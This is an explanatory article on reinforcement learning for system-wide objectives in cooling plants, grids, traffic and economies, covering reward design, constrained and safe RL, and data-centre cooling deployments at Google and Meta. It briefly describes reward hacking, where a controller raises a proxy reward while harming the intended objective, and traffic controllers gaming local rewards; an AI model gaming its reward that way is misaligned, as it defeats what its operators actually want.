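# Reinforcement learning for aggregate objectives in infrastructure and economic control

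## What does it mean to reward a controller for the state of a whole system?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and feedback. The controller acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. In a board game the reward can simply record a win, but in infrastructure and economic control it usually describes something much larger than any one decision, such as the energy a cooling plant uses, whether a power grid keeps running, how long a city's drivers spend on the road, or how well off the households of a simulated economy are. Goals like these, which concern the state of a whole system, are aggregate objectives.

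### One step in a cooling plant

Large buildings shed heat through a chiller plant, a group of refrigeration machines, pumps and outdoor cooling towers that chills water and circulates it through the building. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes an RL controller that engineers at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems, used to run two such plants.

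Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements, including water temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running, and sends back 12 settings. Some settings switch equipment on or off. Others are setpoints, target values that lower-level equipment tries to hold, such as a temperature between 40 and 52 °F for the water leaving a chiller. The reward for each five-minute interval is the negative of the energy the whole plant used.

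In the vocabulary of RL, the readings are the state and the twelve settings are the action. (The word "state" flatters the readings a little, since no set of sensors describes a plant completely.) The policy is the learned rule that maps the one to the other. Training aims to find a policy that does well over many steps, so the quantity it tries to maximise is a sum of rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

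Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and n is the horizon, the number of steps ahead at which the sum stops. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, a unit of energy used an hour from now counts for about 0.89 of a unit used now, and one used a day from now for about 0.06. Luo and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes discounting, and stopped the sum at a fixed horizon of 15 minutes, or three steps, partly because facility managers find a fixed horizon easier to understand.

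A controller must act before it knows the sum of rewards, so it has to predict it. The value function gives the expected sum from a given state if the controller follows a given policy, and the action-value function gives the expected sum if it first takes a particular action in that state. The cooling controller learns an action-value function from past operation. At each step it scores up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discards those it predicts would break a limit, and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use after penalizing uncertain predictions. About one step in twenty, it explores by trying a combination that looks promising but is less certain. Exploration can temporarily worsen a running plant's performance, but a controller that only repeated its best-known action would never learn whether another was better.

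### Why a whole-system total is awkward to learn from

The meter gives one number for all twelve settings, so nobody can tell from it which setting saved the energy. This is worth accepting because the cooling towers affect how much power the chillers use. Running the tower fans harder uses more power but produces colder water, which lets the chillers use less. A reward based only on the chillers' power use would therefore favour running the fans at full speed, regardless of how much power they used. Metering the whole plant removes that incentive.

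Actions also have delayed effects, and the delays differ. In the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, a new flow-rate setpoint takes effect within about five minutes. A decision to switch a chiller off holds for two hours, because the operators forbade frequent switching, which wears the machine. The order in which chillers run matters only over weeks, since the operators want the running hours balanced. No single horizon suits all three decisions. A reward summed over 15 minutes misses most of the effect of switching off a chiller, while one summed over several weeks would make the effect of a flow rate hard to separate from everything else that happened.

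The reward also depends on conditions the controller can't change. A hot afternoon raises the energy bill whatever the settings. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, a study of heating in a simulated house, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) call the weather and the heat given off inside the building disturbances outside the controller's influence. Traffic demand and electricity demand are similar disturbances in other systems. The raw reward therefore reflects both the quality of the policy and the conditions that week, so a policy that scored badly in August may well be better than one that scored well in October.

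Finally, designers must build the objective from quantities they can measure. They can meter energy use, but they can't measure comfort directly, so they use air temperature as a substitute. Even direct measurements can be unreliable, since a plant's temperature sensors drift over months and then jump when someone recalibrates them. The measurable quantity that designers train on is the proxy reward, and what they actually want from the system is the intended objective. Li (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Applications*, illustrates the gap with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold but did not mean to include his food or his family. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises the proxy reward in a way that harms the intended objective.

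### Four ways of writing the objective as a number

The simplest reward is based on a metered total. In the cooling plant, it is the negative of the kilowatt-hours used in each step. This requires little judgement about what to count, but a controller with only this reward would score highest by switching everything off. Keeping the building cool therefore requires either a constraint, which is a limit stated separately from the reward, or a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward when the controller breaks a limit.

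A weighted sum puts several measures into the reward itself. Liebeskind and colleagues write one version as

r = −(energy) − w × (degrees outside the comfort band)

The weight w sets how much temperature deviations count relative to power use, since the two have no common unit. In their scaling, with w = 1, a room one degree outside the band reduces the reward as much as a heating system drawing 4 kilowatts in a house of 192 square metres. With w = 0.1, the same degree counts as much as 400 watts. Neither figure is correct in any technical sense, so somebody has to decide how much electricity to use to avoid discomfort. In practice, designers often set the weights by trial.

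When the main goal is to keep a system running, designers can reward each period without failure. For example, a grid controller gets one point for every five minutes without a blackout. Alternatively, the controller can get 0 until a failure and −1 when it happens. With a discount factor γ below 1, this also favours delaying failure, because a later penalty is discounted more. Under both schemes, the reward stays constant until the failure. A grid with ample spare capacity therefore earns the same reward as a grid one broken line away from a blackout, and the controller has to learn the difference from what happens afterwards.

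When the system is a population, the usual tool is a social welfare function, a formula that turns the outcomes of many people into one number. For example, the reward for a simulated tax-setter could be total income multiplied by an index of how equally households share it. Choosing the formula is an ethical choice, and a learner will pursue one formula as well as another. If two households have incomes of 10 and 90 under one tax schedule and 45 each under another, a plain sum ranks the first schedule higher, by 100 to 90. A sum of square roots, which gives an extra unit of income more weight when it goes to the poorer household, ranks the second higher, by 13.4 to 12.6.

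### When many controllers share one total

The cooling plant has a single controller, but a city may have hundreds of traffic lights, each learning its own policy. Training several learners in the same system is called multi-agent RL. The simplest scheme gives every learner the same reward, such as the negative of the city's average travel time. This is attractive because all the learners then have the same goal.

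Rewarding controllers for the state of a whole system makes it hard to tell which actions earned the reward. *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (2020), a paper on controllers that direct data through a network, separates two problems that are both called "credit assignment". The first, which a single controller also faces, is working out which past action deserves credit for the current reward. The second is dividing a team's reward among its members. Suppose one junction out of a hundred finds a better timing in the same minute that ten others try worse ones. Average travel time rises, so the junction's reward falls and its training pushes it away from the improvement. A junction with useless timing can also collect a rising reward because the others got better, so nothing prompts it to change. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem.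 Le and Ta (2026) explain in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that the noise in the learning signal grows with the number of learners, which is a problem for systems the size of a city.

Designers therefore often give each controller a local reward, based only on the part of the system it can observe directly. A traffic light might lose a point for every car queuing at its own junction. Local rewards usually make learning faster because the feedback is quick and depends little on what happens across town. They also need no city-wide measurement. But a junction can clear its own queue by releasing cars into a street that is already full, and if enough junctions do so, travel times across the city get worse. The local reward is thus a proxy for the aggregate objective, and a less direct measure of what the city wants.

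Between the two lies the difference reward, which *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) explains by asking what would have happened in a world where the controller had not acted:

difference reward = (system total) − (system total had this controller not acted)

If drivers lose 100 hours with the junction's new timing and would have lost 130 without it, the junction's reward is 30. This keeps the aggregate objective and removes most of what the other controllers contributed. Its weakness is that the 130 is never observed, so someone has to simulate or estimate such a figure for every controller. Le and Ta propose another compromise, in which each controller also receives credit for its neighbours' rewards, but only from the moment its own action could have affected them. For a traffic light, that would be roughly when a car it releases reaches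 the next junction.

### Two neighbours of RL

Aggregate objectives do not necessarily require RL. Engineers have long pursued them with model predictive control (MPC). *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. At each step, the controller measures the system's current state, uses a model to predict the results of different action sequences over a limited horizon, and finds the sequence that best meets the objective within the system's constraints. It applies only the first action, then repeats the whole process at the next step.

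MPC and RL differ mainly in when they do their heavy computing. MPC does it during operation, while RL typically does it in advance, during training, so the trained policy needs little computation to turn readings into actions. An MPC controller therefore needs a model simple enough to optimise over in the time available, whereas RL can train on a simulator of almost any complexity, because the policy doesn't need the simulator once it is in service. MPC includes limits directly in the problem it solves, but RL has no equally natural place for them. If the operators change the objective, an MPC controller can use the new formula at the next step, but an RL policy may need retraining. Luo and colleagues chose RL because MPC would have required them to develop, check and maintain a detailed physical model of each building.

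In practice the distinction is not sharp. Like an MPC controller, the cooling controller searches through candidate actions at every step. It evaluates them with a learned prediction of the total energy use that follows each action, without a physical model of how the plant's water and machinery will behave along the way.

A prediction model can also advise people who then carry out its recommendations, as one did in Google's data centres from 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that human operators vetted the system's recommendations and put them into effect. In the later version, the software sends its chosen actions to the plant every five minutes, and the local control system checks them and carries them out. The neural networks may be much the same in both versions, but operators who vetted every recommendation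 could take account of things the objective left out. Without that vetting, their knowledge has to be built into the reward or the limits beforehand.

### Where the experience comes from

RL needs a great deal of trial and error, and errors on a working power grid can cause blackouts, so most training happens in a simulator, a program that imitates the system. A simulator can run millions of trials cheaply and safely, including ones that end in a blackout, and the designer can test a hundred policies on the same hot afternoon. However, the policy learns to control the simulator, which may differ from the real system. Reiter and colleagues warn that standard RL methods can become biased towards the particular model they train on, and that a policy's behaviour outside its training conditions is hard to predict. One remedy is to train on many simulators with varied properties, which helps if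 the real system falls within their range. A good simulator may also not exist; Luo and colleagues, for example, had none accurate enough for their plants.

The alternative is to learn from logs of the real system. Logs reflect how the system really behaves, including its faulty sensors, but they lack variety because they record only what the previous controller did. The cooling plants had run on fixed rules, so many settings hardly changed from one month to the next. For example, a rule might start a second chiller whenever the building's cooling load passes a certain level. Two chillers then always coincide with a high load in the logs, so no amount of this data can separate the energy used by the extra chiller from the energy due to the high load. A network trained on such logs can predict energy use accurately without using the settings, which makes it useless for choosing them. Rawat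 (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the missing property coverage, which requires the log to contain the actions that the new policy would take.

Logs are also short. A plant with five-minute steps produces 288 examples a day and can't run faster than real time. A learned controller can add the missing variety by exploring while it runs the real plant. The cooling controller did this, and engineers retrained its networks every day on the latest data. RL researchers call this online learning, in contrast to offline learning from a fixed log. But they also use "online" for learning by interacting with a simulator, and Rawat notes that online training almost always happens there. A controller reported to have "learned online" may therefore never have run a real plant.

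## How are limits enforced that the reward does not contain?

The usual way to state a limit alongside a reward is a constrained decision problem (in full, a constrained Markov decision process). It keeps two running totals. One is the reward. The other is a cost that measures how far the system has gone past a limit, for example the degrees by which a server room exceeds its maximum temperature. The task is then to

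maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the amount of violation the operators will accept. "Expected" means averaged over everything the controller can't foresee, such as the weather and the workload.

### Why a bound on an average is weaker than it looks

Suppose a server room must stay below 32 °C. One controller runs it 0.1 °C above the limit for a hundred steps. Another keeps it within the limit for 99 steps and lets it reach 42 °C on the hundredth. Both exceed the limit by 0.1 °C on average, but the second has probably shut down the servers.

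*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cumulative limits, which apply to a sum or an average, from instantaneous limits, which must hold at every step. Most limits on a power grid are instantaneous, although some lines and voltages can stand a brief excess. A limit can also be required to hold only with a set probability. A controller that stays within its limit with 99.9% probability at each five-minute step will break it about twice a week.

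### Putting a price on violations

The simplest way to discourage a violation is a penalty, but it works only if it exceeds what the controller gains from the violation. Suppose that running a plant's water 1 degree too warm saves 20 units of energy on a mild day and 30 on a hot day. With a penalty of 15, the controller runs the water too warm every day. A penalty of 25 prevents this on mild days but not on hot ones, and a penalty of 35 prevents it on both.

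To rule out violations, then, the penalty must exceed the most that any violation could save, and designers rarely know that figure. They also can't just pick an enormous number, because too large a penalty makes a policy overly cautious and reluctant to explore, according to Su and colleagues.

The penalty of 25 can still be appropriate. If half the days are hot and the operators will accept warm water on half of all days, this penalty meets their limit exactly and allows warm water on the days when that saves most. Because a penalty allows any violation that saves enough to outweigh it, it suits a limit on an average much better than a limit that must always hold.

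The Lagrangian method searches for the right price during training. It alternates between improving the policy for "reward − λ × cost" and adjusting the penalty λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d))

Here d is a bound on the average cost and η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. Suppose λ starts at 15, half of each week's days are hot, η is 4, and the operators accept no warm water, so d is 0. In the first week the water is too warm every day, so the average cost is 1 and λ rises to 19. A second such week raises it to 23, which is enough to deter the controller on mild days. After that, only hot days add to the cost, so λ rises by 2 a week and passes 30 after the sixth week, which is enough to prevent violations on hot days too. These six weeks of violations assume that the policy responds perfectly to each new value of λ. A real learner also has to discover by trial which actions are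 no longer worthwhile. If d is above zero, λ falls whenever the average cost drops below d, and the policy may alternate between violating and meeting the limit.

A controller that learns a limit from penalties can break it many times during training. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a controller with a fixed penalty in a simulated data centre with a temperature limit of 32 °C. Over the first 50 days, or 4,800 control steps, some versions broke the limit more than 1,000 times. Some violations were more than 15 °C over the limit, even with a target temperature of 21 °C.

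### Blocking or correcting the action

Other methods leave the reward unchanged and restrict what the policy can do. Action masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. For example, a battery controller loses the option to charge when the battery is full. The guarantee holds from the first step of training, but only for actions that the designers knew to forbid. Identifying those actions is easy when the limit is on the action itself, such as a maximum fan speed. It is much harder when the limit is on what the action causes, because the designers have to work out beforehand which actions would break the limit from which states. A learned controller that sets speed limits on a Tennessee highway combines masking with a safety guard, a fixed rule that changes the policy's output after the policy has chosen.

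Action correction lets the policy choose freely, predicts the result, and replaces an unsafe choice with the nearest safe one:

minimise ‖a′ − a‖², subject to predicted temperature after a′ ≤ limit

where a is the policy's choice and a′ is the replacement. Suppose the policy asks for air at 20 °C and a flow of 10 kilograms per second, and that the servers warm the air by 140 divided by the flow. The room would reach 34 °C. The nearest safe action is air at about 19.2 °C and a flow of about 10.94, which brings the room to 32 °C. ("Nearest" depends on the units, since this sum treats a degree and a kilogram per second as equally large changes.)

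The guarantee depends on how accurate the prediction is. Many versions use a linear model, because the correction then reduces to a simple formula. In the example, a linear approximation around the original choice gives a smaller correction and leaves the room at 32.1 °C. Su and colleagues note that the best-known formula assumes the policy breaks at most one limit at a time. Correction can also reduce the reward, since the nearest safe action isn't necessarily the safe action with the highest reward.

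Filtering by predicted violation, as the commercial cooling controller does, avoids that last problem because it picks the best of the candidates that pass. Rawat gives the test:

predicted value + α × uncertainty ≤ limit

With α = 2, the filter adds twice the model's uncertainty to the predicted temperature and compares the result with the limit, here 32 °C. An action with a predicted temperature of 31 °C and an uncertainty of 0.4 °C passes, because the result is 31.8 °C. An action with a lower prediction of 30.8 °C but an uncertainty of 0.8 °C fails, because the result is 32.4 °C. This margin protects the plant only if the model's uncertainty estimates are realistic, particularly for actions unlike those in its training data. The filter may also reject every candidate action, so the plant needs a conventional controller to take over when that happens.

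Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) combine several of these checks in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*. Their system tests each candidate action in a digital twin, a simulator kept up to date with live measurements from a real plant. It replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones, picks the best candidate, and can then ask an engineer to approve it, change it or choose a conservative alternative. They report full compliance with the temperature and humidity limits and an energy saving of 4.09%. Both results come from the same digital twin they used to train the policies. The twin's error in predicting the cooling plant's power averaged 1.86%, so the saving isn't much larger than the prediction error.

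### Spending an allowance

Lyapunov methods are named after the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. The function assigns each state a number, rather like stored energy. If every action lowers the number, the system settles down. Su and colleagues cite a voltage controller for local grids that has a formal stability guarantee of this kind.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the idea to constrained decision problems. There the function L acts as an allowance for future cost, and an action is acceptable only if

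cost now + expected L(next state) ≤ L(current state)

With an allowance of 10, an action with a cost of 2 must lead, on average, to states with an allowance of 8 or less. If the allowance L is never negative and starts no higher than the limit d, the expected total cost can't exceed d. This turns a limit on a whole run into a check on each step. But it bounds only the expected total, so it doesn't rule out a large violation over a short period, such as one very hot afternoon.

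The difficulty is finding L. The 2018 method computes it by linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, and always returns a policy that meets the bound. Large or unknown systems need approximations, which were tested on a two-dimensional planning problem. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the method to continuous settings such as valve positions, but claims only "near-constraint satisfaction" there. Su and colleagues found few uses in power systems, where a suitable function is hard to find and many limits must usually be met at once.

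Many plants already have a controller that operators trust, even if it wastes energy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, use it as the yardstick. They point out that a policy can meet a bound on expected cost and still have runs with very high costs. Their method instead requires, at every step of every run,

cost so far ≤ (1 + k) × trusted controller's cost so far + b × steps so far

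With k = 0.1 and b = 0.05, if the trusted controller would have built up a cost of 10 over 20 steps, the learner's cost may not exceed 12.

The learner can't observe that 10, because the trusted controller isn't running the plant. It therefore calculates a cautious lower estimate from the costs it has seen and from how far its own actions have departed from the trusted ones. This estimate determines how far the next action may be from the trusted one. If the policy chooses an action beyond that limit, the method replaces it with the nearest allowed action. Staying close to the trusted controller allows larger departures later.

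The guarantee covers early training, when the policy may perform very badly. The designers must know upper limits on how sharply costs and states can respond to a change in the action. They also need a trusted controller under which small disturbances don't grow without bound. Overestimating the limits preserves the guarantee but leaves less room to improve. If the best policy behaves very differently from the trusted controller, some reward stays out of reach no matter how long training continues. The guarantee is also relative to the trusted controller, so if that controller lets the room overheat, the learned policy may too. Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated scheduling of computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions. It never broke the bound, while ordinary and constrained RL both did.

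### Imitation and correction in a simulated data centre

Wang and colleagues measured the violations that penalties allowed, then built a framework called Safari to prevent them. In the first stage, the policy learns to imitate a conventional controller from its logs. With this stage alone, there were no violations for three days, but they began on the fourth as the policy explored. The second stage therefore corrects the policy's actions every 15 minutes, using a model that predicts the room's temperature.

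That model has to predict overheating from logs in which the room never overheated. A neural network trained on such logs predicted it badly, and became accurate only when trained on data from random actions, including unsafe ones. No operator would supply that data. Wang and colleagues instead used the equation for heat flow in a room and fitted its one unknown constant to the safe logs. The better of two versions had an average error below 0.9 degrees, even on unsafe states absent from those logs.

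With a simple daily workload, the version using this equation broke the limit five times in 50 days of learning. Correction with a linear model broke it hundreds of times, as did a scheme that switched to maximum cooling only after the room had overheated. A harder test used the recorded workload of 4,000 servers, which changes within each control step. For this test, Wang and colleagues added a version that assumes the steepest rise in server power found in earlier data.

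| Controller | Total power (kW) | Violations | Excess in the worst quarter of violations (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.69 | not given | not given |
| Penalty only | 79.48 | 3,446 | 7.13 or more |
| Safari, heat equation | 81.27 | 42 | 1.31 or more |
| Safari, steepest rise assumed | 82.22 | 18 | 0.73 or more |

The safest version used about 3% more power than the penalty-only controller but had 99% fewer violations, which seems worthwhile. Some violations remain because the workload is random and can rise faster than it ever did in the earlier data. Wang and colleagues suggest a standby cooling unit as a final safeguard.

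The energy figures need more caution than the violation counts. All of these results come from EnergyPlus, a building simulator, and the conventional controller only held a temperature and was not designed to save power. In the earlier penalty-only runs, the servers themselves used over 20% less power because their simulated fans slowed when the incoming air was cooler. Much of the saving therefore depends on how well the simulator models those fans.

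### What has run on real equipment

The methods with the strongest guarantees are mostly not the ones that have been used most in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms. Prediction filtering has run in the two commercial cooling plants. Su and colleagues also list a rule-based shield, a method related to masking, that worked in a real building.

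The Lagrangian method can't guarantee that a limit holds, but DeepThermal used it to tune combustion in four coal-fired power stations in China. The policy trained entirely on one to two years of logs, so any violations during training didn't affect the boilers. In experiments lasting 1 to 1.5 hours each, combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%. The experiments were too short to show how often a rare violation would occur.

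A longer trial relied on penalties alone to represent the temperature limits. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran a learned controller in a working data centre for 2,000 hours and report no violations. For each temperature sensor in the cold aisles, the reward loses a weighted amount of

ln(1 + exp(temperature − limit))

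The penalty is about 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. It therefore discourages warming before the room is too hot, but it never rules out any action. The training probably also contributed a good deal to the clean record. The policy learned from logs, so it did not need to experiment on live servers, and a term in the training kept it close to actions the earlier controllers had taken. Zhan and colleagues compared it with other methods on a separate test rig of 22 servers, because violations were unacceptable in the working data centre.

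Su and colleagues think such trials belong in buildings and other small systems. For central dispatch of a power grid, which decides how much each power station generates, they still prefer optimisation with an explicit model, because even RL methods designed for safety may occasionally break a limit.

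## What have data-centre cooling controllers optimised, and how much energy have they saved?

Data-centre operators usually measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Suppose a site's computers use 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day, its cooling uses 4.5, and everything else, such as losses in power conversion, uses 7.5. Its PUE is 112 / 100 = 1.12. A site where only the computers used energy would have a PUE of 1.

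### What the ratio leaves out

PUE counts all energy used for computing as useful. If the operator installs new servers that do the same work on 80 MWh instead of 100, and the overhead stays at 12 MWh, total energy falls from 112 to 92 MWh but PUE rises from 1.12 to 1.15. Kava (2014), a Google vice president, describes how engineers had to take some servers offline for a few days, which would normally have worsened the site's PUE. They used a predictive model to adjust the cooling and limit the increase. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) analyses a year of data from the American supercomputer Frontier. Its PUE stayed close to 1.05 for most of the year but rose at very low computing loads, because the pumps and fans draw some power however little work the machine does.

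PUE can also improve while total energy use rises. Servers have their own fans, which may speed up when the incoming air is warmer, and PUE counts the fans' electricity as computing energy. If warmer air cuts cooling energy by 1 MWh but makes the server fans use 1.2 MWh more, the total rises from 112 to 112.2 MWh, yet PUE falls to about 1.11. PUE also excludes water use, although many sites evaporate water to cool their air, partly to save electricity.

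The first of these gaps matters little for a controller that can only adjust the cooling. Such a controller can't switch servers on or off, so lowering PUE is nearly the same as lowering total energy. Server fans and water use are still a problem, because the cooling settings affect both.

### Google's advisory system of 2016

Google's engineers began by predicting PUE. Kava reports that their early models were 99.6% accurate, but high accuracy is easy to achieve because PUE varies so little. A model that always predicted 1.12 would be 98% accurate on a day when the true figure was 1.10. Still, an error of 0.4% is only about 4% of the overhead at a site with a PUE of 1.12, so the models could probably detect fairly small improvements.

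*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the system that followed. A group of neural networks, trained on logs from thousands of sensors, predicted average future PUE. Two more groups predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether its recommended settings would break an operating limit. Operators decided whether to act on the recommendations.

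Evans and Gao report a 40% cut in cooling energy, which they equate to a 15% cut in "PUE overhead", presumably the part of PUE above 1. At the example site, a 40% cut would save 1.8 MWh of cooling energy, or 15% of the 12 MWh of overhead. This would lower PUE from 1.12 to about 1.10 and the site's total energy use by 1.6%. The same cut would save a much larger share of total energy at a less efficient site. Zhan and colleagues put cooling at 30–40% of energy use in a typical large data centre, and at 35% the cut would lower total energy use by 14%.

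The published evidence is a graph of one test day at a live data centre. PUE drops when the recommendations are switched on and jumps back when they are switched off. Switching within a day is sensible because the equipment stays the same and the weather has little time to change. But Evans and Gao chose the day as typical, and they don't report how many days were tested or how much the results varied. They also write "up to 40 percent" in one place and "consistently" 40% in another. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim was criticised for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, and attributes the criticism to a 2018 paper from Google itself.

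### Direct control in 2018

The operators liked the savings but, according to Gamble and Gao, said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators had also learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment. This can save energy with fans, because a fan's power use grows with roughly the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed can therefore move as much air as one at full speed while using about a quarter of the power.

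The 2018 system therefore sent its own settings to the plant every five minutes. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and discards those with low confidence.
- It checks the best actions against limits that the operators set, and the plant's local control system checks them again against its own limits.
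- Continuous monitoring looks for any breach of the limits.
- A breach automatically switches the plant to a neutral state.
- The transfer is smooth, so the equipment doesn't change abruptly.
- The software, which runs in the cloud, stays in constant communication with the plant.
- The site's conventional rules remain available as a fallback controller.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands supersede the software's.

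Google also confined the controller to a narrower range of operating conditions than the plant could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety, and they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They don't report how often any of the eight mechanisms took effect.

The savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These are reductions in the power needed per ton of cooling (about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal), not in PUE or total cooling energy. Measuring per ton keeps a busier data centre from making the savings look smaller. However, a ton of cooling takes less power on a cold day, and the savings were measured against the plant's performance before AI control rather than by alternating days with the controller on and off.

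Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to data, since the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to over 80 million in the same period. That is plausible, but the graph shows only that the two rose together. Winter may also have contributed, because the graph covers less than a full year, including a whole winter, and the controller exploited cold weather. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-centre operator whom they quote, was surprised to see the controller use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

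A second surprise came during a tornado watch in the American Midwest. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018), a short summary of a trade-press report, describes the controller choosing settings that operators found counterintuitive but that, on closer scrutiny, were right for saving energy in those conditions. Neither account describes an operator overriding the controller. Both were published as success stories, so they give little evidence of how often the controller's surprising choices were mistakes.

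### Learning to run a server floor in a few hours

A separate Google experiment controlled cooling on the server floor, where air-cooling units blow air over coils of chilled water and on to the machines. In *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) describe a controller that learned a linear model of the floor from data and used it to choose actions by MPC. The model predicted the next temperatures and air pressures as weighted sums of recent readings, control settings and outside influences such as server load.

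A linear model has relatively few weights to estimate, so it needs much less data than a large neural network. Lu and colleagues report that the controller learned to regulate temperature and airflow safely in a few hours, and ran more efficiently than the existing controllers. But a linear model can't represent effects that change with the operating conditions, such as the steep rise in fan power at high speeds. This may not matter much over a narrow range of conditions, especially since MPC replans from new measurements at every step.

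### Was Google's system reinforcement learning?

Lu and colleagues call their experiment RL "in the wild", but Zhan and colleagues use the same method as an MPC baseline for testing RL. The main Google system is harder to classify because Gamble and Gao describe what it did but not its algorithm.

The case for calling it RL comes largely from later work. Luo and colleagues say their RL controller for commercial buildings builds on expertise from Google's data centres. The two controllers also choose settings in much the same way, discarding options that look unsafe or uncertain and then selecting from the rest by predicted energy use.

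Rawat nevertheless declines to count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed RL without a public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. The same section of the survey still uses the usual label, referring to "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling". Evans and Gao had promised a publication explaining how the 2016 system worked, and Rawat objects to the lack of such technical detail.

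Luo and colleagues' controller learns to predict energy use from past operation, which by itself is ordinary prediction. It becomes RL when the controller also acts on the predictions, tries uncertain actions to learn from them, and retrains on the results. Gamble and Gao report that their controller improved as data accumulated, but they don't mention deliberate exploration. The 2016 system is even harder to classify as RL, since it learned to predict PUE from logs and left the decisions to people. This doesn't change how much energy Google saved, but it makes the savings poor evidence for RL in particular.

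### Meta's airflow controller

Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a learned policy that has set the airflow in one pilot region since 2021. Most of Meta's existing data centres cool their servers with outside air, misted with water when it is too hot or dry. The air must stay between 18 and 30 °C and between 13% and 80% relative humidity, and the conventional system still controls both temperature and humidity in the pilot. Meta chose airflow for the learned policy because it largely determines how much power the supply fans use and how much water the air needs.

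Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator rather than on working servers. Meta (2022) had earlier warned that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power. In training, Meta starts the simulator from a recorded state of a real building, tests various airflow settings, and keeps those with the best reward for energy or water use. The policy then learns to reproduce those choices. The simulator can also generate weather and server loads that the logs don't contain, so Meta can prepare a policy for a new building with no history.

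The main constraint is preventing hot exhaust air from leaking back to the front of the servers. Meta does this either by limiting how much the air warms in the cold aisle, the corridor from which the servers draw air, or by keeping the pressure there higher than on the exhaust side.

Over a couple of years of varying weather, the pilot used an average of 20% less supply-fan energy and 4% less water, and Meta reports that temperatures never left the permitted range. If fan power follows the cube of fan speed, a 20% saving requires about 7% less airflow. For one example week, Meta plots the learned airflow setting against the one the old system would have chosen. If it calculated the savings in the same way, the comparison uses the same weather for both controllers, but the fan-energy saving is an estimate rather than a difference between two meter readings. By 2024 Meta was extending the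 controller to its other existing data centres.

### Learning from logs in a working data centre

Meta calls its method "offline" because the training happens in a simulator. Zhan and colleagues use the word in the stricter sense, for a policy that learns only from logs. They had 15 to 20 months of them for two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China, which hosts a large video-sharing website. The policy sets the fan speed and the chilled-water valve of each air-cooling unit every five minutes. Its reward is

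r = r₀ − β₁ Σ(fan speed)³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(cold-aisle temperature − 25)) − β₃ Σ(valve opening) − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(outlet temperature − limit))

The sums run over the cooling units or the temperature sensors, r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive, and the outlet temperature is the temperature of the air leaving each unit. The number 25 is the cold-aisle limit in °C. Each weight β is one divided by its term's average size in the logs, so the fan, valve and temperature terms have a similar scale.

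This reward uses two proxies for energy use rather than meter readings. The cube of the fan speed represents the fans' electricity use, and the valve opening represents the energy that chillers elsewhere in the building use to cool the water. The valve opening is a much cruder proxy than the fan term.

The data centre's operator allowed the policy to control only 4 of the 10 or 11 units in each room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. Zhan and colleagues compared it with the existing controllers, which adjust each unit separately according to its own sensors. They measured the electricity used by the cooling units as a percentage of that used by the servers:

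| | Existing controllers | Learned policy, all units | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 4.32% | 3.40% | 21% |
| Room B | 6.04% | 4.85% | 20% |

With partial control, the reductions were 14–18%. Even the largest reduction equals only about 1% of the servers' electricity, because these units use little power. The full-control results come from one day in Room A and just over two days in Room B, in October and November, while the baselines come from several hours in May. In a longer and more convincing test, the learned policy ran four units in Room B for 14 days, and the existing controllers ran them for the next 14. The policy used less cooling electricity at every level of server load, and both it and the existing controllers kept the cold aisles below 25 °C.

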